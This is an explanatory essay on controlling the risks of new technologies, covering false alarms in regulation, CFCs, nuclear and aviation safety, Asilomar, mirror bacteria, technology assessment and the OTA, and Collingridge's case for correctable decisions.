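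Only four of the 88 cases passed. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than feared. In 1976 it began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. From 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. It was also slow to permit food irradiation, which kills germs. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, governments had taken no action, or the critics had considered only one of several risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

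Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their study shows that critics' lists are unreliable, but it can't show how often precaution goes wrong, because nobody counted how many precautionary rules governments had made. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people who objected to regulation, and such writers choose cases that make a good argument. Their lists would also miss products abandoned before launch because of an expected ban.

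The definition of a false alarm also keeps the count low. It excludes unsettled cases, even if a government has restricted the product for decades, and rules that are far too strict for a real but tiny risk. Without the unsettled cases and those that were neither false alarms nor real risks, the list has 4 false alarms and about 30 real risks, so about 12% of the alarms were false. That is a better comparison than 4 in 88, but it comes from the same unrepresentative list.

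A false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the swine flu vaccine. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, it was worth its price at any probability above

135 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 2% or 135 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 3.5%.

Lawsuits and other expenses raised the final bill to around $225 million, which puts the threshold between 3% and 6%. Officials had reason to think the risk was higher, since they knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. But between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 people who received the vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million of those who did not. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs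 of an epidemic. Others thought that distribution would then take too long, because in 1957 massive outbreaks had begun when only about a quarter of the doses had been given. Storing the vaccine would have avoided nearly all of its side effects, but an epidemic might again have spread before most doses were given.

The harm from restricting food irradiation was less visible. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies reported fewer surviving offspring among animals that ate irradiated food. It approved no further uses until 1983, although the World Health Organization had declared food irradiated at ordinary doses safe in 1981. American officials later estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs. By then, many shoppers did not want irradiated food, and companies still rarely use the method.

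## Technologies whose risks were controlled and technologies whose risks were not

Societies have controlled some dangerous technologies and failed to control others, and comparing them shows when the Collingridge dilemma has been a serious obstacle. The legal scholar Edward Parson makes this comparison in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, mainly for environmental and safety risks in rich democracies since the 1970s. He looks at how well people understood each risk and how much power they had to reduce it. Often one was strong enough to make up for weakness in the other.

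| Kind of risk | Early knowledge | Power to control | Parson's examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cause of harm | Good, even if the technology is new | Moderate, against resistance | Pollution from burning fuel | Fairly good |
| Precaution built into equipment and routine | Poor, because disasters are rare and complicated | Strong | Nuclear power, airlines | Fairly good |
| Danger arising in research itself | Very poor | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Fairly good |
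| Newly discovered cause of harm | Poor until someone finds the mechanism | Weakened by wide use | Smog, acid rain, CFCs | Slow and contentious |
| Danger that depends on how people respond | Poor until many people use it | Weak, because it means controlling users | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Difficult |
| Loosely defined technology | Poor, because one name covers many things | Weak, because rules miss their target | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | Difficult |

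Parson does not claim that these groups are complete or that they never overlap.

### Familiar causes of harm

When the cause of harm is familiar, the remaining obstacles are mostly political. Parson thinks time then favours control. As pollution grows and engineers improve filters, opponents of control find it harder to argue that the pollution is too small to matter or that the filters are impractical. He adds that this counts as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

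By his own figures, the success can be modest. Air pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 23,600 early deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. This 44% fall in six years is a real achievement, but it came more than 50 years after London's smog of 1952 had shown that coal smoke could kill thousands of people. Lead was also a known poison, yet leaded petrol stayed on sale for most of a century. Such risks are "well managed" only in the sense that ignorance was not the main reason for delay.

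### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best example of a technology whose risks were discovered late but still successfully controlled. Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive for petrol, developed them with colleagues in 1928 to replace the poisonous fluids then used in refrigerators, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and using the breath to blow out a candle.

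By the early 1970s companies were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, for spray cans, foam and refrigeration. The British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and saw no conceivable hazard in them. Then in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone:

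Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine, which can then destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | A plausible mechanism, but no measured loss of ozone | The United States banned most CFC spray cans |
| 1985 | Spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, for disputed reasons | They signed a general convention without limits on CFCs |
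| 1987 | The cause of the Antarctic loss was still unsettled | They agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| 1988–1992 | Chlorine from CFCs was the main cause | They agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996 |

Governments restricted CFCs in stages as the evidence grew. They could justify banning CFC propellants in spray cans on little evidence because pumps and other propellants were cheap. Replacing the CFCs in every refrigerator was a bigger step, and governments took it when the evidence was stronger.

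CFCs could still be controlled so late because only about 20 companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also let governments tighten the limits as they learned more. It gave poorer countries extra time to comply and, from 1990, financial help.

The late discovery still had lasting consequences. A molecule of CFC-12 stays in the air for about 100 years on average, so about 61% of any release (e^(−50/100)) remains after 50 years. Scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066. The main long-term substitutes also turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them.

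Luck also helped. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought the result would have been a catastrophic loss of ozone everywhere during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

### Airlines

Aircraft and nuclear reactors can fail in more ways than engineers can list. Parson argues that people have controlled the danger anyway because they built precaution into the machines and into how staff work. A fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, and hardly anyone campaigns against strict safety.

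The main method is to add independent safeguards. If each of three fails 1% of the time, all three fail together

0.01³ = 1 time in a million.

The designer doesn't need to know which fault will occur. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood that disables all three at once, the true risk is about 100 times higher than calculated.

Airlines have an excellent safety record. From 1968 to 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight, compared with about one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Tens of millions of flights a year give investigators many small failures to study, and one lesson can protect thousands of identical aircraft.

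Aviation safety regulation can still fail when a design is new. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots about the software. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018. The US regulator then estimated that as many as 15 more might crash over the life of the fleet if the fault was not fixed, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days. They had the power to do this all along, and the US regulator's estimate had given it enough information to act months earlier.

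### How safe has nuclear power been?

Parson makes his most disputed claim about nuclear power, the technology Collingridge considered the strongest example of his dilemma. Parson calls the safety record of civilian nuclear power a remarkable success. He puts the expected deaths from radiation at zero for Three Mile Island in 1979, and at one or two, both among plant workers, for Fukushima in 2011. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the explosion in 1986, and he expects about 4,000 more to die of cancer. On these numbers, he writes, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet reactors, suffered three Chernobyls a year and still saved lives:

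3 × 4,035 = 12,105 deaths, against 13,200 from coal.

Other counts are much higher. Parson attributes about 50 deaths to the Fukushima evacuation, but the prefecture has linked more than 2,300 to the hardships that followed the disaster. Not all of those people were fleeing radiation. The estimate of 4,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl covers only the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. A 2006 study by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. If that is right, even one accident like Chernobyl a year would kill more people than American coal pollution did in 2010.

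Nuclear power has still been far safer than coal, because the world has had only one accident as bad as Chernobyl in about 70 years of nuclear electricity. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and have had three major accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. The future rate is harder to judge, because three events are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% range runs from one accident in about 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. With 440 reactors in operation, that means one accident somewhere in the world every 5 to 73 years. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge.

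Fukushima also casts doubt on Parson's explanation for the good record, because the organisations he credits with controlling the risks had a warning and did too little about it. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant could withstand. It did not build new defences, and the regulator did not require them. Three years later a wave of about that height flooded the backup generators. An inquiry by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the industry, the regulator and the government.

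The sociologist Charles Perrow objected more generally, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave operators little time to react. Extra safeguards can make such a system more complicated. In 1966, part of the fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit because a metal plate, added late as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant. Perrow's theory gives no expected rate for such accidents, so the small number so far cannot refute it.

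Nuclear technology has dangers besides fatal accidents. Parson considers the most serious remaining risks to be long-lived waste and the diversion of nuclear material into weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### Dangers that depend on people, and technologies that are hard to define

Phones became dangerous on the road because drivers chose to use them there. Parson expects the same problem with any product that has many uses, especially if it tempts people to take a benefit now and risk harm later, or to gain at others' expense. Controls then have to apply to users. In 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, Washington became the first American state to ban texting while driving, and nearly every other state followed. Legislators acted unusually quickly, but police can rarely see what a driver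 is doing with a phone, and around 3,000 Americans a year still die in crashes involving distraction of some kind.

When the public uses one name for many different techniques, lawmakers may restrict the wrong ones. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the EU's strict rules for genetically modified organisms. Older crops, whose breeders had used radiation to cause random mutations, were exempt, so a small, deliberate change faced far heavier regulation than thousands of unknown ones. Rules can also be too narrow. Parson notes that researchers easily got around clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell work by changing their methods.

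### Asilomar and the risks of research

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to pause certain experiments until researchers better understood the dangers.

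About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded in 1976, and began relaxing them within three years as experience and further tests proved reassuring. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

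Nobody at Asilomar could say how likely a disaster was, so in Collingridge's terms knowledge was very poor. But the researchers and the agencies that funded them could stop the work themselves, and no industry yet depended on it, so the pause caused little disruption and was easy to reverse.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The restraint agreed at the conference bound scientists who worked openly and cared about their reputations.

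Parson is also unsure how much credit the scientists deserve. They may have assessed the risk well, or they may have gone through a ritual and been lucky. He has the same doubt about physicists who, before switching on new particle colliders, studied whether the machines could destroy the Earth. Two safe outcomes can't settle the matter, because even if each project had carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, there would have been a 64% chance (0.8²) that both ended safely.

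Parson left a third case open, experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The US government paused funding for some of this "gain-of-function" research in 2014, then lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced reviews of individual projects. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the earlier rules with a ban on federal funding for any such work it classes as dangerous, and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. According to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), some experts fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. After Asilomar, officials could relax the rules as the feared harm failed to appear, but scientists still disagree about the danger of gain-of-function research after more than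 a decade.

### How often the dilemma binds

These cases prove that late control can succeed and that early restraint is possible. But Parson chose well-known cases after seeing how they turned out, so, like collections of famous wrong predictions, they cannot show how often societies find out too late. His list also omits harms that nobody has noticed yet, for which the information problem is worst.

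Parson's groups are also difficult to use for predicting which new technologies will be hard to control. In 1930 a chemist would have classed CFCs as a familiar kind of risk, because she could test whether they were poisonous or flammable, and they passed both tests. They moved to the group of newly discovered harms only in 1974. When a product is launched, a regulator can tell whether it is versatile or made by few companies, but not whether it could cause damage in some unknown way.

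### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a harder test of early control because they don't exist yet and nobody knows what the outcome will be. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

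In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, warned in the journal Science that nobody should. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins often fail to trigger important defences, such as antibodies. Mirror bacteria that got through a cut or the lining of the gut might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.
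2. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.
3. Mirror bacteria would not starve, because some nutrients have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can already live on such nutrients alone.
4. Nobody could produce enough mirror antibiotics or resistant crops to protect whole ecosystems.

Engineers could design mirror bacteria to depend on a chemical that exists only in the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues reply that the bacteria might evolve to survive without the chemical, and that another laboratory could remove the dependence fairly easily. They estimate that the ability to build a mirror bacterium is at least ten years away.

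Much of the biology behind the warning was old. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recalls that when the geneticist George Church was asked about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first said they could not infect us. He later signed the warning. Some scientists had raised concerns before 2024, but none had published a thorough analysis. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, say they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. The US National Science Foundation made two grants linked to mirror life in 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. So for at least 14 years, the obstacle was partly that few people had looked closely, owing more to inattention than to a limit on what anyone could know.

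Funders responded first. The Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee supported a worldwide moratorium. On 28 July, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a policy that bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded laboratories would take a new law, and the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless certain foreign institutions or individuals are involved.

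No binding global ban on mirror life exists. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a scientific meeting in Singapore in September 2026, points out that the worst predictions are extrapolations that nobody could confirm without making the organism. The article also reports steady progress towards artificial cells. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living chemicals to assemble a cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

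The case for acting before anyone has proof rests on how little society would lose. Adamala and colleagues think that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Suppose the bacteria would nevertheless bring $10 billion in benefits, and that their escape would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's output of the world economy. A ban would then be worth its cost at any probability of escape above

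10 billion ÷ 100 trillion = 0.01%.

Anyone can justify a ban this way by imagining a large enough disaster, so the calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for the danger. Here the evidence comes from known biology, and researchers can test parts of it safely, for example by studying how immune cells react to mirror proteins.

Waiting for warning signs would be a poor strategy for preventing mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable signs and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They add that everyone able to build mirror life has to refrain. If ten laboratories were able to build it and each had a 95% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten would refrain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work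 openly with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which includes several Chinese scientists, is drafting recommendations on where to set limits.

Scientists disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror cell a ban should apply. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could make it much cheaper to produce drugs that last longer in the body, but it would also bring researchers much closer to a living mirror cell. Banning it would leave more time to catch someone who breaks the ban, though patients might go without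 useful medicines. A ban on only the last steps would sacrifice almost no medical benefit, but a laboratory that ignored it could finish the work quickly.

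## Ways to look ahead and to keep decisions correctable

Governments can respond to the Collingridge dilemma by trying to learn about a technology's effects earlier, or by making decisions that are easy to reverse once the effects appear. Collingridge preferred reversible decisions, but many institutions governments have set up since the 1970s try to look ahead.

### Methods of looking ahead

A technology assessment usually starts with a question from a legislature or ministry, such as what a new genetic test would mean for patients. A team reviews the research, interviews makers, users and critics, works out who would gain or lose under different policies, and publishes its findings. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) gives three purposes for this work: informing officials, finding out what different groups hope and fear, and setting research priorities. Some assessments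 ask citizens to help judge the technology. In others, analysts work with designers while the product can still change.

Horizon scanning is a search for developments that few people have noticed yet. Contributors send in candidates, and a panel scores them for novelty and importance, discusses them and publishes a shortlist. In 2009 the ecologist William Sutherland and colleagues listed 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife conservation. Ten years later they judged that five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had caused widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. That is a good record, although the group graded its own list and did not count the important issues it had missed.

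A Delphi survey collects expert opinion without a meeting, where a famous or forceful person might sway the others. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. In an early experiment at RAND, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

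Combining opinions helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's forecast of a date has a typical error of s years, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n).

If each expert's forecast is typically off by 10 years and the errors are unrelated, averaging 20 forecasts reduces the typical error to 2.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the experts read the same journals and share the same assumptions, averaging 20 forecasts reduces it only to 7.2 years, and averaging 200 reduces it to 7.1.

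In 1999 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed Delphi experiments in which researchers could check the answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Many of these experiments tested students on general knowledge, which is easier than forecasting technology. The 1964 RAND report was a Delphi study, and its forecasts did no better than guesses in Mullins's sample.

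Scenarios are stories about how events could develop, and planners use them to test a plan without claiming to know what will happen. A port preparing for driverless lorries might ask how soon the lorries will become cheap and whether the law will require a human on board. Two possible answers to each question give four scenarios. The port can build wider lanes now if they would be useful in all four, and delay a training centre for remote operators if it would be useful in only one.

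*Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) reviewed 17 exercises that used scenarios or similar methods to guide research. Most explored a technology's possible effects, but only five openly questioned its purpose. People who discuss only side effects have already accepted that someone will build the technology.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the best-known institution for technology assessment, in 1972 to get early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff worked with outside panels that included people from opposing sides. OTA's reports normally set out several options without recommending one, which helped its reputation for neutrality but makes its influence hard to trace.

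According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet: Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA had about 200 staff and a $22 million budget in 1995, and it produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in all. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1990 survey of congressional staff in which half called OTA very useful and none called it "not useful". A 1993 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one centre-left, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

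Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) anyway, by ending its funding in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the federal government, and Congress itself was an easy place to start. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Critics had also complained that OTA's studies took too long. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists.

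Members of Congress kept using OTA's work. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. At a hearing that November, lawmakers cited a 1993 report in which OTA had warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could kill up to three million people. The report gave them reliable facts in a crisis eight years later, but their use of it does not show that it had led anyone to prepare.

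The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In a Congressional Research Service report, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Sargent (2020) counts 16 technology assessments by GAO from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. OTA had averaged about 35 publications a year, though many were shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand it to 140.

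Congress also asked the National Academy of Public Administration whether it needed more scientific advice. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office. According to the Congressional Research Service report, the academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA because Congress had already spent years building up GAO. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts, especially among conservatives, about how effective OTA was and whether its model suits Congress today.

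In October 2026 five House members from both parties introduced a bill to revive OTA under a new name. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the new office would watch for important emerging trends and answer members' requests for technical help within 14 days. That would address the complaint about speed, but in two weeks an analyst can only summarise existing research. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that similar bills failed in earlier years and that this one doesn't specify a budget. The latest funding request was for $6 million, about a sixth of OTA's 1995 budget in 2019 dollars, and inflation since 2019 makes the share smaller still.

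Without independent advice, legislators depend more on companies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026) says company-sponsored briefings now fill much of the gap on artificial intelligence. The US government similarly left research on leaded petrol to the companies that sold it.

### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

Even an excellent assessment can fail to reach anyone who can change the technology. The political scientist David Guston developed anticipatory governance partly in response to this problem. He defines it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight, which means exploring several possible futures; engagement, which means involving the public; and integration, which means having social scientists and ethicists work alongside engineers.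 Guston compares this capacity to physical fitness, which prepares people for demands they cannot foresee, and he does not claim that anyone can predict which future will happen.

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a similar approach, responsible innovation, in 2013. They define it as taking care of the future by looking after science and innovation together in the present. They ask researchers and funders to do four things:

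- anticipate what could follow from the work, including effects nobody intends
- include people outside science in discussing it
- reflect on their own assumptions and motives
- respond by changing direction when they learn something important

The last is the hardest, because the others cost only time and a change of direction may mean giving up a project.

Stilgoe and his colleagues had seen this happen. In 2011 British researchers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up and spray it into the air. The water was harmless, but they wanted to learn about equipment that might one day spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the Earth. The public body funding the project asked an outside panel to review the test using criteria drawn from responsible innovation. The panel wanted more work on public opinion and on where the research might lead, so the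 funder postponed the test. The review may not have been what ended it, because when the researchers cancelled the test in 2012 they cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent application.

### Does speculation distract from the present?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks much of this effort to imagine the future is misguided. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he accepts that people should prepare for accidents. Firefighters practise for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station because planes and power stations already exist, and similar accidents have happened. He also accepts projections of rising sea levels, which extend a trend scientists can already measure.

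He objects to studying the effects of technologies that depend on breakthroughs nobody has made, such as a machine that reads minds. To work out what the machine would do to privacy, an analyst would need to know how it works and how people's lives and values will have changed by the time it exists, which nobody can know. She would also be judging the choices of people whose experience she does not share. Calling the machine a "possible future" also makes it seem half inevitable, so people discuss how to prepare for it before asking whether they want it.

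Nordmann says that this habit draws attention away from other developments. Energy experts concentrated on the newest inventions and overlooked fracking, an old technique for extracting oil and gas that went on to change energy markets. He thinks analysts should study the history of similar technologies, monitor what is happening now, and debate visions of the future as proposals that people can accept or refuse.

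Other scholars have defended speculation. Guston replied that ignoring the future to concentrate on the present may help today's injustices continue. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, reports arguments by Rebecca Roache, Armin Grunwald and Cynthia Selin that imagined futures can be useful even if they never happen, because they reveal what people currently assume and value. De Jong adds that an unlikely outcome may deserve attention if the harm would be vast.

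Nordmann's distinction is also difficult to apply. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and doing so would take several breakthroughs, but scientists can already test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. A warning about mirror life therefore concerns both a hypothetical technology and existing biology. Nordmann's fracking example is weak evidence too, because it shows that experts neglected an old technique but not that thinking about the future made them do so. A horizon scan that included old techniques might have identified fracking.

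De Jong proposes matching the method to the technology's maturity. While a technology consists mostly of promises, analysts should ask who is making them, what assumptions the promises rest on and who would bear the consequences. As the design settles, they can study the technology's effects in more detail. This answers much of Nordmann's complaint about wasted effort, but a regulator facing a possible catastrophe may have to study the effects long before the design settles.

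### Has foresight changed decisions?

There is little evidence that foresight has changed decisions, and most of it consists of single cases. Supporters of OTA say it improved a Social Security Administration plan to buy computers, saving $368 million, enough to fund OTA for about 17 years. But reviewing a planned purchase is much easier than foreseeing the social effects of a new technology.

Better examples come from Denmark, where the Danish Board of Technology held "consensus conferences" from 1987. At each one, a small panel of citizens questioned experts for several days and then wrote a report for parliament and the press. The American scholar Richard Sclove credited these conferences with influencing parliament's decisions to limit the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance, leave genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme, and ban food irradiation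 for everything except dried spices. Parliament might have done some of this anyway. Food irradiation was also one of the four confirmed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found, so a panel can influence a decision without improving it. Denmark later withdrew the board's status as a public body, and it became a private foundation in 2012.

Foresight seems to have worked well for encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. The US standards agency started looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first new standards in 2024, before anyone was known to have built such a computer. It helped that Shor had proved the danger mathematically, which few people who warn about a technology can do.

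Elsewhere foresight often comes too late or has little effect. Critics cited in the OECD chapter complain that assessments involving the public have little impact on decisions. In *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) say that foresight is often just an extra section in a grant proposal, covering a few years and written by experts in one field. They add that in several regions, developers of genetically modified crops consulted the public only after settling their commercial plans, when people could do little except support or oppose the product.

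A fair test would compare similar decisions made with and without an assessment, ideally with the assessments assigned at random. Nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, a government can reasonably pay for foresight because it costs little compared with a major mistake, but it should not assume that foresight will prevent one.

### Collingridge's criteria

Collingridge wanted decisions to be corrigible, so that people can find and fix errors quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling describe further criteria in his work. People should keep other options available, and the result should not depend heavily on getting the decision exactly right. Society should be able to repair particular faults and also to redirect the whole technology, which Collingridge called controllability.

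A health ministry could apply the criteria when deciding whether to buy a single medical records system for all hospitals or let each hospital buy its own, as long as all the systems can exchange data.

| Criterion | One national system | Separate systems with a common standard |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are cheap to find | Serious faults may appear only after years of development | The first hospitals to install a system find its faults |
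| Errors are cheap to fix | Changing supplier disrupts every hospital | One hospital can change supplier |
| Options stay open | Rival suppliers may leave the market | Several suppliers stay in business |
| A wrong choice does limited damage | Every hospital has the faulty system | Only some hospitals have it |
| Society can redirect the technology | One ministry can order a change | Many hospitals must agree or obey a new rule |

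The separate systems do better on the first four criteria. The national system may do better on the last, because a single owner can give orders. It may also be cheaper per hospital if it works.

England tried something close to the national system in 2002, when the government began a programme to give the health service electronic records through a few very large contracts. The programme was eventually costed at more than £11 billion. In 2011, after long delays and with many hospitals still waiting for their promised systems, the government announced that it was dismantling the programme. The United States instead paid hospitals to choose their own systems. The share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, but doctors often could not send records from one company's system to another's. The American approach avoided one huge failure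 but led to many smaller ones, which a stricter common standard at the start might have prevented.

### Small steps

Collingridge's preference for small steps came largely from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that governments do better by "muddling through" than by following a grand plan. In Lindblom's account, officials make limited changes to what already exists, and the groups affected object, bargain and adjust. Their objections expose mistakes that a central planner would miss. Collingridge went further and advised governments to avoid any decision they could not take in small steps. He also wanted them to stop giving subsidies and tax breaks to favoured technologies, because such support increases a commitment before anyone knows whether it is a good one.

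Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's view that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". Such vetoes could make entrenchment worse. They would let residents stop a dangerous plant, but they would also have let the makers of leaded petrol block every attempt to remove the lead. Letting groups veto new commitments, but not corrections to old ones, would fit his aims better.

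Small steps may also be too slow for a problem such as climate change, as Genus and Stirling acknowledge. They reply that many small changes can add up to a large one, though they do not think this fully removes the difficulty. Solar power supports their reply. Households and companies can add a few panels at a time, yet world capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 1,400 in 2023. Coal-fired power stations are harder to close in small steps, because each one is a large plant with its own workers and owners.

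### Laws that make correction easier

Legislators can build correction into a law with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the law, whereas opponents would normally have to win one to repeal it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave the police and intelligence agencies new surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. A sunset clause therefore makes legislators decide again, but it does not ensure that they decide carefully. They need new evidence by the expiry date if they are to do more than repeat the old debate.

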